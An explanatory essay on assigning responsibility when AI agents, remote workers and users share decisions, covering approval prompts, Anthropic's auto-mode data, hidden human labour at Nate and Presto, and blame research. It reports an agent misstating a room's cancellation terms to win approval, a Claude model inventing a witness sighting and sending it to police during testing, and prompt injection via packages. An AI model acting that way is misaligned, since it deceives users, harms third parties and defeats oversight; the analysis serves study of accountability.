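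Approval can also cover more than one action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask the user to approve a whole plan, a batch of related actions, or only actions that reach outside a sandbox (a sealed-off area where mistakes do limited damage). A user who approves a plan to update a billing page has authorised steps they never saw. A refusal is ambiguous too, because the agent may try to reach the same result in another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that software distinguish refusing one action from ruling out an approach. The study interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115.

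In a takeover, the user controls the agent's browser temporarily, perhaps to enter a password. The website may record all the clicks under one account, so only the agent's log can distinguish the user's clicks from the agent's. Corrections are easier to attribute because the user has to write something. Silence is harder to interpret because the user may have agreed with the agent or been away from the computer.

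### An approval for a different purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent to book two nights in a hotel in Lyon for under €300, with free cancellation. The agent finds a non-refundable room for €236, describes it wrongly and asks for approval. The user approves, and the agent pays. A week later the user cancels the trip and the hotel keeps the money. The agent's log has one entry for the purchase, "Approved by user, 10:13". The table shows what a fuller log would contain.

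| Time | Entry | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 10:09:20 | User asks for free cancellation | The user had already ruled out this room |
| 10:13:41 | Checkout page shows "€236, non-refundable" | The agent had access to the correct terms |
| 10:13:44 | Agent's summary reads "€236, free cancellation" | The mistake arose here |
| 10:13:50 | User, who sees only the summary, approves | The approval was for a refundable room |
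| 10:13:58 | Agent orders the non-refundable room | The order differs from what the user approved |

The short log records the click accurately but attributes to the user a choice they never made. The user decided to buy a refundable room for €236, but no such room was on offer. The agent selected a non-refundable room and removed the fact that would probably have led the user to refuse it.

The but-for test alone doesn't distinguish the user's approval from the inaccurate summary. A refusal would have prevented the purchase, and an accurate summary very probably would have too. On Chockler and Halpern's scale, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1. Their separate measure of blame does distinguish the user from whoever was responsible for the summary, because the user had no reason to think it was wrong.

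Small changes to the story would change the attribution. If the prompt had displayed the checkout page and the user had approved within a second, the user would be partly responsible for the failure. If the hotel had changed its terms after 10:13:44, the summary would have been correct when the agent wrote it. An investigator would need stored copies of the page and the prompt to tell these cases apart.

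One remedy is to have ordinary software, instead of the agent, copy the price and terms from the order into the prompt. The software could then tie the approval to that exact order, so that any change to the order would cancel the approval. This would also help prevent the system from executing a different action from the one the user approved, a problem that *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes from earlier research.

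An approval prompt can describe an action accurately and still leave out information a person needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that this information may not be in the action itself. For example, an agent might ask to share a folder with a supplier half an hour after copying a customer list into it. Similarly, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026).

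### How often people approve, and how closely they look

The largest body of data comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The study analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) from products that other companies had built on Claude.

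At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.

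Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that anyone was watching for danger. The most common reason, behind 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. Anthropic's incomplete list of common reasons does not include stopping a harmful action. The experienced users were also unusual. The figures cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February had averaged about five a day.

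Claude often stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and requested approval or confirmation in only 11%. When a user picks from such a list, the user is answering a question the agent framed, much as remote operators in the roadworks simulator chose among suggested paths.

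Turn length matters too, because one instruction may have to cover everything the agent does before the next one. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Among the sampled tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. This is probably an overestimate, because Claude classified the calls and researchers who checked its work found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. This share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. All the data come from one company's models, and about half the tool calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to test for.

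Anthropic's August article has more direct evidence on approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The difference suggests that people exercise judgement when they see a proposal they can understand. The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most prompts probably concern safe commands.

To test whether people check what they approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Planted tests like this would also help evaluate content moderators. Anthropic tested the same commands on auto mode, in which a classifier makes permission decisions in place of the user. The full breakdown below is derived from the published totals.

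| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Fatigue seems to have contributed, since testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

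Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans. Commenting on the figures, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he wanted more independent confirmation that auto mode protects against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as a software package with instructions to download a second package, which then steals data.

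The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous work.

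In auto mode, a classifier rather than the user allows an action, under rules that Anthropic largely wrote. The user may have done no more than leave a default setting unchanged. A useful log would therefore show whether the user approved an action, a standing rule allowed it, or a classifier passed it. If all three appear as "approved", nobody can tell whether a person was involved.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who reviewed code carefully and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A developer may review the finished code thoroughly and still miss a command that deleted a file or read a password, because such a command does not have to leave a trace in the code.

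Among developers aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines have changed, were less likely to approve several types of sensitive action without close review. That fits the idea that people review better when they can see something concrete. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so many disputes may have no record beyond what the product keeps by default. All of these findings are self-reported by volunteers, who do not represent all developers.

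People without a software background also approve actions they did not ask for. Yan had 113 of them supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants approved or blocked each action individually, some relied on an automated reviewer, and others wrote their own standing rules in advance. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and 20.1 percentage points less than individual approval. Participants had set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under these rules.

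In most of these cases a person did click "approve", and a log recording that would be correct, but the click may not have expressed what the person wanted. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. If a product turned a tired user's approvals into a permanent rule, later actions would rest on a decision the user never knowingly made.

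### Linking an agent to a person

An outsider affected by an agent needs to know whose agent it was and what its user had allowed it to do. *PegasusAI Studio* separates these questions. Identity links an agent's actions to a user, and authorisation determines which actions the agent may take alone.

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, Tobin South and colleagues (2025) propose a way to record which user authorised an AI agent, building on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "sign in with" buttons. One digital credential identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do. A hotel that received these credentials could check that a real customer had authorised the agent to make bookings.

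But the token would not show who chose the non-refundable room in Lyon. If it permitted hotel bookings up to €300, the agent had the authority to make the purchase even though it went against the user's wishes. Delegation records show what the agent was permitted to do, so an investigator would still need the instruction, the summary and the order to determine who made the choice.

Tracing a decision becomes harder when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose the travel agent program hands the payment to a sub-agent with the message "Book this room for €236". The sub-agent doesn't receive the condition about cancellation, and its log records only the program that called it. Each hand-over should therefore include a reference to the user's original instruction and to the authority granted, and the sub-agent should not be able to widen that authority.

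Engineers can record these chains with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing what software does. A trace divides a run into steps and gives each one an identifier and a link to the step that started it. Like the W3C's PROV model, it shows how steps connect but doesn't prove which steps changed the outcome. Someone also has to keep the whole chain. Anthropic writes that it cannot reliably join separate requests from other companies' products into sessions, so the company that built the product may hold the only complete record.

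The usual record for code is its version history. Git, the most widely used system, stores an author for each change, and a coding agent can add a line naming itself as co-author. The line shows that an agent took part, but not whether it wrote one function or the entire change. A developer can also delete the line. Even when it is present, it may not prompt extra scrutiny. Earlier research cited by Salerno and colleagues found that changes marked as co-authored by AI received fewer recorded comments and reviews than human-only changes, and that developers merged them faster.

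NIST, the US standards agency, took up these problems in a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST asks how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents, including how to link an agent to the user it acts for and how to log its actions. The paper is not binding, and identifiers will help outsiders only if the websites that agents visit can read them.

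### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and for more than two months nobody outside Anthropic knew where the tip came from. Anthropic was testing the model by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for information about the murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

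No person approved the submission. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or use accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that these limits "did not rule out form submissions". The model invented the sighting and sent it. Anthropic had chosen to run the test on live websites and had left the model to work out which forms were harmful. The false murder tip was arguably destructive because it could waste detectives' time, but a rule that depended on the model recognising this was a poor safeguard.

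Neither the police nor Anthropic connected the tip the police had received with Anthropic's log of it at the time. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the submission in the website's records only after that, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

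Until then, the police had a message that read as though a human witness had written it. If the website stored a network address, the address might have pointed to a data centre, but probably not to a particular model, test or employee. An agent identifier attached to the form could have provided that link if the website had recorded it, but a detective who took the tip seriously would have had no reason to look for one. Identification also works only for agents whose operators want to be found.

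The case also shows the limits of keeping a log. Anthropic could eventually reconstruct what had happened, but its record did not help the police for more than eleven weeks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. It does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, so the public needed the police statement to match the incident to a website. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

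### Who led the research?

Attribution matters for credit as well as for harm. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" could mean choosing a question, designing an experiment or carrying it out, and the percentage does not show how people and the model divided those steps.

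The ratings came from Anthropic's own models. In the company's autonomy study, Claude mistakenly reported human involvement that wasn't there, which understated its own role rather than exaggerating it. A model that rates written records could also miss a conversation in which a researcher suggested the main idea. Researchers who worked on the projects could check the estimate by rating a random sample without seeing the model's scores.

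A dispute over a biological discovery also concerns how much people steered AI agents. Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The company has said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

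Both sides could be right about most of this. Hundreds of agents may have done all the searching after a person chose the databases and told them which patterns to look for. The dated instructions and the full list of candidates before anyone selected from it would help show how much the people contributed.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to publish such evidence in mathematics. It suggests grading results by how autonomous the AI was, from mainly human work through collaboration to essentially autonomous work. A separate grade would rate the significance of the mathematics, so that an autonomous proof of something minor does not sound like a breakthrough. The paper also proposes human-AI interaction cards, which set out the important exchanges between the people and the model behind a result.

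A card is more informative than a percentage because readers can judge whether a prompt contained the key idea, but its reliability depends on what its authors include. If they gave a model hundreds of open problems and published the one proof that worked, they also contributed by choosing the problems and recognising the correct answer. A card that showed only the successful conversation would omit that work.

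## When does hidden human work behind an AI product mislead?

Hidden human work misleads when customers or investors believe a machine produced a result that people produced, and the truth would have affected their decisions. It rarely misleads when people only help to build the machine. Nearly every AI system learned from examples that people labelled, and few shoppers would take "AI checkout" to mean that no one had labelled the images used to train it.

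Checking is harder to classify. A worker who audits last week's receipts to measure the error rate doesn't change what anyone paid, but one who corrects a receipt before the shop charges the customer has decided the price. The two may watch the same video and make the same clicks, and both sets of corrections may later train the software. The but-for test distinguishes them by whether a particular customer's bill would have been different without the worker.

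Hidden human work misleads when the software gets credit for decisions that people made. Buyers then treat the workers' record as evidence of how well the software performs, and investors assume that the company can grow without hiring. The software also gets blamed for workers' mistakes. A customer who receives the wrong shoe size will fault the app and never learn that a person chose the size. This is the reverse of the usual attribution problem, in which a remote worker may be blamed after a robotaxi crash for a decision that was mostly the software's.

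### Nate's shopping app

Nate, a New York start-up, offered an app for buying things from any online shop with a single tap. AI was supposed to pick the size, fill in the billing and delivery details and confirm the order. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the company's founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand, and that the automation rate was "effectively zero percent" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

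The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also sued him. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 for the failure rate "today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". He replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at that time. His answer excluded failed cards and sold-out goods and assumed users who represented "the entire world", so the defence might argue that he meant the software's potential, although the investor had asked about its current performance.

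Trying the app would not have exposed the problem. One investor's employee made a test purchase, and it went through. Engineers allegedly stood by during demonstrations, and workers had a "VIP" list of potential investors whose orders they were told to complete promptly. Nate's internal dashboard displayed the real automation rate, but prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a "trade secret". Robotaxi companies give the same reason for withholding their intervention rates, though Waymo's published staffing numbers show that it has too few remote staff for each car to have its own driver. Comparing how many contractors Nate had with how many orders it received might have alerted investors in the same way.

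In October 2021, a natural disaster in the Philippines created a backlog of purchases, and Saniger had an employee set up a backup call centre in Romania, according to the indictment as quoted by PhilSTAR Life. This was close to a but-for test of whether people were completing the orders, because losing a call centre should have made little difference if software had been completing them.

That autumn Nate also began using bots, which completed a significant share of orders without manual work. The SEC still objects to how Saniger described the technology, because he had told investors that Nate's neural networks used websites as consumers do, when the bots could only handle websites they had been trained on. A company can therefore report its automation rate accurately and still mislead people about how far the technology will scale.

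Nate closed in January 2023, seven months after a news article questioned its use of AI, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars. Saniger, its former CEO, pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and may live in Spain on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The SEC wants him to repay his gains with interest, pay penalties and be banned from running public companies, according to its *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). The criminal and SEC cases were both still at an early stage in June 2026, and the criminal court had scheduled a conference for 5 November, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026).

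### Presto's drive-through voice

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system that takes drive-through orders. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025) explains how the first version of the company's own technology worked:

1. Software turned the driver's speech into text.
2. A worker elsewhere, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order.
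3. Software turned the confirmation into speech for the driver.

The driver heard only a machine, but a person entered every order. The software could still cause mistakes. If it transcribed "no onions" as "more onions", the worker might follow the transcript and enter the wrong order, and only a recording of the driver would show where the error began.

Presto told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by the workers abroad. The table compares the two companies' claims with the regulator's account.

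| Company and date | What investors heard | The SEC's account |
|---|---|---|
| Nate, February 2020 | Automation succeeds 93–97% of the time | People completed virtually all orders (alleged) |
| Nate, spring 2021 | Neural networks make the purchases | Automation rate "essentially zero" in June (alleged) |
| Presto, October 2022 to May 2023 | The product eliminates human order taking | With Presto's own technology, remote workers entered every order |
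| Presto, January 2023 | "Non-intervention" above 95% | The rate left out remote workers |

In October 2022, one Presto executive advised colleagues against quoting an "automation rate" to customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. Three months later, another executive objected that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy when "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto corrected itself in stages after it learned of the investigation. In October 2023 it disclosed that remote workers entered and corrected orders. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed these workers. In December it explained that this figure applied only to a few restaurants testing a newer version, and that the workers handled 100% of orders at most of the others. It also disclosed that restaurant staff did not intervene in 85% of orders on average. So at a typical restaurant, Presto could have reported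 a high non-intervention rate if it counted only interventions by restaurant staff, or a rate of zero if it also counted those by remote workers.

Presto also described technology from a supplier, Hi Auto, to investors as its own. Until September 2022, every unit Presto had deployed ran on that technology.

In January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto to stop violating securities law but did not fine it, after considering its poor finances and its cooperation. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. A lender foreclosed on the business, and investors bought it. Restaurant Business' *Presto raises $10M to fuel its AI drive-thru system* reports that the company now operates as Presto Phoenix and supplies 12 restaurant brands. Its co-founder told the magazine that accuracy had improved but declined to give a number. QSR Web's *Presto raises $10M to expand drive-thru Voice AI technology* (2026)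 reports that the company has since raised another $10 million.

An accuracy figure would not show who takes the orders anyway, because people can be accurate too. Other suppliers and restaurants use measures that differ in the same way as Presto's. *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the burger chain has halved the orders that need "crew intervention" since January. That count is useful to a manager who pays the crew, but it would miss any help from outside the restaurant. The supplier Arc claims to get more than 95% of orders right on its own, and Fortune (2026) reports that Arc checks both whether the AI finished without any human help and whether the food matched the request. Arc's definition is much better for attribution.

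### Amazon's shops without tills

Amazon disputes that people did the work in its Just Walk Out shops, where customers pick up goods and leave without paying at a till. It credits computer vision, sensors and several kinds of AI. According to Retail Insight Network, The Information reported in 2024 that the system had needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-May 2022, against an internal target of 20 to 50. Other outlets retold this as a thousand people in India watching shoppers.

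Amazon's Jon Jenkins called the idea that reviewers watch shoppers live "completely not true" in Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024). The company said its staff label data to improve the software and do not watch live video to produce receipts, according to *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*.

The denial may be accurate without settling the question, because a reviewer can determine a bill from a recording. The best public clue is in RetailWire's *Amazon Just Walk Out*, which mentions The Information's finding that relying on reviewers often delayed receipts. If receipts were delayed until reviewers had finished, at least some reviewers were helping to produce the bill, though they may have confirmed the software's total nearly every time. The 700 reviews also don't mean that people checked 70% of sales, since one complicated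 shopping trip could need several reviews.

This case is therefore much weaker than Nate's or Presto's. The figure is also old. Payments Dive reported that Amazon announced a new model in 2024, which the company said was more accurate and produced receipts faster. Amazon could resolve most of the dispute by publishing the share of receipts that a person changed before the customer was charged.

### Robots with a person inside the headset

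Robot makers can be open about the human work and still leave buyers with the wrong impression of how much there is. In October 2025 the robot company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. It told buyers they could book a company "Expert" to guide the robot remotely through chores it did not know. Joanna Stern, who tried NEO for the Wall Street Journal that month, reported that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it during the chores she saw.

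1X disclosed its operators in the terms, but buyers may not have understood how often they would need one. "It sometimes needs help" could describe a robot that gets stuck once a month or one that cannot yet load a dishwasher alone. The difference matters for privacy as well as value, because the operator sees inside the home. 1X said that owners would approve the sessions and could put parts of the home off limits.

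Demonstrations give viewers less evidence of who is in control. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025 called "Autonomy Visualized", an Optimus robot raised its hands to its head and fell over backwards. Many viewers thought the gesture looked like an operator taking off a headset. The suspicion is reasonable, but the video cannot prove who was controlling the robot, and a robot's own software can also produce odd movements. Tesla could address the suspicion by releasing the control log. Robot makers could avoid such disputes by labelling each demonstration as autonomous, teleoperated or mixed.

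### What makes a claim misleading in law

In US securities law, a false statement matters if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider the fact important. A statement can also break the law if it misleads listeners by leaving out a fact. Under the provision used against Presto, the SEC needs to prove only negligence. The fraud claims against Saniger require more, and the SEC alleges that he acted knowingly or recklessly.

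Presto's case shows why a technical definition may not protect a company. An analyst who covered its stock understood "non-intervention" to mean no human intervention of any kind, and would have considered the truth material when rating the stock. Presto's own definition did not protect it because the company had not told investors what it was counting.

US consumer law applies a similar test to advertising. The Federal Trade Commission asks whether a claim is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices. Customers and investors can reach different answers about the same product. Someone buying trainers through Nate might not have minded that a person typed in the address, as long as the shoes arrived, though some would have objected to a stranger handling their details. To an investor, using people to enter orders meant that every new customer would add to the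 wage bill.

By these standards, "driverless" is a fair word for a robotaxi that occasionally sends a question to a remote worker, because the ADS is still driving. The word becomes doubtful when a remote operator steers the car, even if nobody is in the driver's seat. "Autonomous" is vaguer. Most passengers would probably accept that an autonomous car can request help when it can't handle roadworks, but not that a person has to approve every junction. Between those extremes, much depends on the company's other claims. "Without human intervention" is false if people help even occasionally. If the company gives a percentage, it encourages people to rely on that figure.

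The consequences of remote help matter as well as its frequency. A parent might care more about one remote answer that sends a car past a school bus than about a thousand that help cars find a parking space. The legal test is importance, so a company can't assume that help is immaterial just because it is rare.

Companies that use remote staff have a good defence if they disclose it. People make many automated services safer, and a rule that treated any human help as proof of a sham would encourage companies to remove it. A start-up may also sensibly do a job by hand while it develops the software, as long as investors know. According to Quinn Emanuel, even Saniger relied on the distinction between legitimate human help and a sham. After the 2022 article, he purportedly said that Nate used people only for tasks such as labelling data, assessing payment risks and completing "edge cases". That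 arrangement would have been acceptable if his description had been accurate.

The defence weakens as the hidden work becomes routine, but nobody knows exactly how routine it must be before a court would reject the defence. Quinn Emanuel points out that earlier AI cases ended in settlements that left the limits of liability unclear, and that Saniger's is the first heading towards trial. Even a verdict against him might give little guidance on occasional help, since a jury that found people had done nearly all the work would not need to decide how much is too much.

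## Who is blamed, and who is liable, when neither clearly acted?

When a person and a machine both contribute to an accident, people tend to blame the person more, though the size of the effect varies greatly between experiments. The newer laws on driverless vehicles mostly hold a company responsible first. Whether either result is fair depends on what the person could see and could have done differently.

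An invented case helps to compare the arguments. A driverless car stops at temporary traffic lights beside roadworks and sends a remote agent the question "Is the light green?" Low sun shines into the camera. The screen offers only "Yes" and "No", and the company expects a reply within a few seconds. The agent, who works abroad for an outsourcing firm, answers "Yes", but the light is red. The ADS has weak evidence that it is red but follows the agent's answer, and the car hits a cyclist.

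### Could it be nobody's fault?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. He starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means that people must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives.

In Matthias's first example, a NASA technician remotely steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. In a second version, the vehicle has learned from experience which terrain is easy to cross, and it drives into the hole by itself. The technician gave no command, and the programmer can argue that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had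 learned on Mars.

Like the technician, the roadworks agent had a poor view. But the company chose the camera, the two-button screen and the time limit, while nobody chose the sandstorm or the distance to Mars. An engineer may also have written the rule that made the ADS defer to the agent, and could have predicted its effect. Matthias's argument is stronger if the ADS learned from thousands of past answers how far to trust agents, because then nobody set the level of trust. Even so, somebody decided to let it learn this and could have tested it on pictures with glare.

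Philosophers who deny that there is a responsibility gap argue that designers and operators put the system on the road knowing it would sometimes fail, so they are responsible for its failures even if they could not predict each one. Matthias partly anticipates this argument when he accepts that a manufacturer of self-learning lifts might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings, but he treats that as separate from responsibility for a specific failure.

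He is right that the two differ. A company that expects one wrong answer in 10,000 has chosen to run that risk without choosing to hit this cyclist. For remote assistance, though, the deniers seem to have the better case, because wrong answers are a foreseeable part of the service and companies can test how the ADS handles them. Their argument is weaker when no reasonable test would have revealed the problem.

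Sometimes responsibility is hard to assign because too many people contributed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. Her example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that it was hard to determine the responsibility of key individuals.

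In the roadworks case, one person worded the prompt, another left out a "Can't tell" button, a manager set the time limit, and an engineer wrote the deference rule. Each may have a reasonable excuse. The screen's designer might have expected clear pictures, and the engineer might have assumed that agents could decline to answer. Nyilasy and colleagues mention a related idea, "responsibility abundance", where several parties could be responsible and it is unclear how to choose among them. Better records would help here because they could show which contributions mattered, but they would not close a true responsibility gap, where nobody would be at fault even if all the facts were known.

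### When the nearest person absorbs the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, protecting the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the partial nuclear meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

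Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but argues that those mistakes drew attention away from the people who had designed and run the plant. She also says that moral crumple zones do not form in every accident. The Therac-25 technicians largely escaped blame because they could not have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and because the accidents became public only after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects crumple zones mostly immediately after highly publicised accidents.

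Neither the software nor the safety driver clearly acted in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with the driver at the wheel. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. Two months later, the NTSB reported in preliminary findings that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's original automatic braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving.

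Our roadworks agent controlled the answer, but not the picture, the available options or the rule that gave the answer so much weight. Putting most of the blame on the agent would therefore create a moral crumple zone. The premature "human error" headline about the Austin school bus violation may be a real example.

Unlike Elish's operators, remote workers are usually involved without the public knowing. A safety driver appears in the police report and on video, but an agent in another country appears only if the company or an investigator mentions one. Until then, people will probably blame the car or the company. So the company has some power over whether the agent becomes a crumple zone.

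### Being in the loop is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) approach the problem from the design side in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from the debate over autonomous weapons but also apply their account to self-driving cars. They argue that a person "in the loop" may still lack control, either because they cannot influence the parts of the process that matter most or because they have too little information or too few options.

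They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant facts around it and to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one human involved in the system's design or operation.

The roadworks car fails the tracking condition. Its designers presumably wanted it to stop at red lights, and it had some evidence that the light was red, but their rule made it go. Tracing is harder to judge. The company could point to the agent as the responsible human, but the agent saw a poor picture and may not have known that "Yes" would override the ADS's own reading. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that people have meaningful control over a system if they cannot appreciate what it can do. The engineer or manager who understood and approved the deference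 rule is a better candidate. If nobody understood the rule, the system was not under meaningful human control.

This account is most useful before an accident, when designers can still add a "Can't tell" button or change the rule. It is less useful for dividing blame afterwards, because several people may satisfy the tracing condition to different degrees.

### What people do when asked to assign blame

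Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) tested how people assign blame in five studies of imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control of the car. One drove, while the other monitored and could step in. Participants mostly rated from 0 to 100 how much each was to blame and how much each caused the death.

When only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed that one much more, by 64 points in the first study and 58 in the second. It made little difference whether the mistake was the human's or the machine's. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more in every study.

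| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemmas in which the car must hit either one person or five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper-style articles | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Realistic newspaper-style articles | 2.6 points |

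The fifth study is the best guide to the American public, and it found a small effect. It repeated the fourth study with a different sample, and the effect fell from 10.7 to 2.6 points, probably more because of who took part than because of what they read. In the first study, participants also blamed a machine driver less for the same behaviour when a human was monitoring it than when a second machine was (57 points against 68).

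*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence for Elish's prediction, because the study also measured whether people thought the driver could have avoided the crash. The 250 participants read about a driver who failed to take over when a car that had driven itself for a long time suddenly asked them to. In some versions the driver had been paying full attention, and in others they had been looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming.

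Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to take control, but did not blame them less or shift blame to anyone else. They rated the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver, and the vehicle about 65 points less. Whether drivers had chosen the distraction or their minds had wandered made no significant difference. Arguably, drivers accept a duty to watch the road when they use such a car. A remote agent who waits for requests has no such duty, so the result may not carry over to remote agents.

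Even people with no control can receive some blame. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants. Participants held robotaxi passengers more responsible than ordinary taxi passengers for injuring a pedestrian, though neither could control the vehicle.

People may also blame themselves more when they work with an AI. In one of Nyilasy and colleagues' studies of bank lending, participants who imagined being the employee rated their own responsibility at 56 out of 100 with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one. The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as less autonomous, which makes the human seem to be the one with real discretion. They did not preregister the studies.

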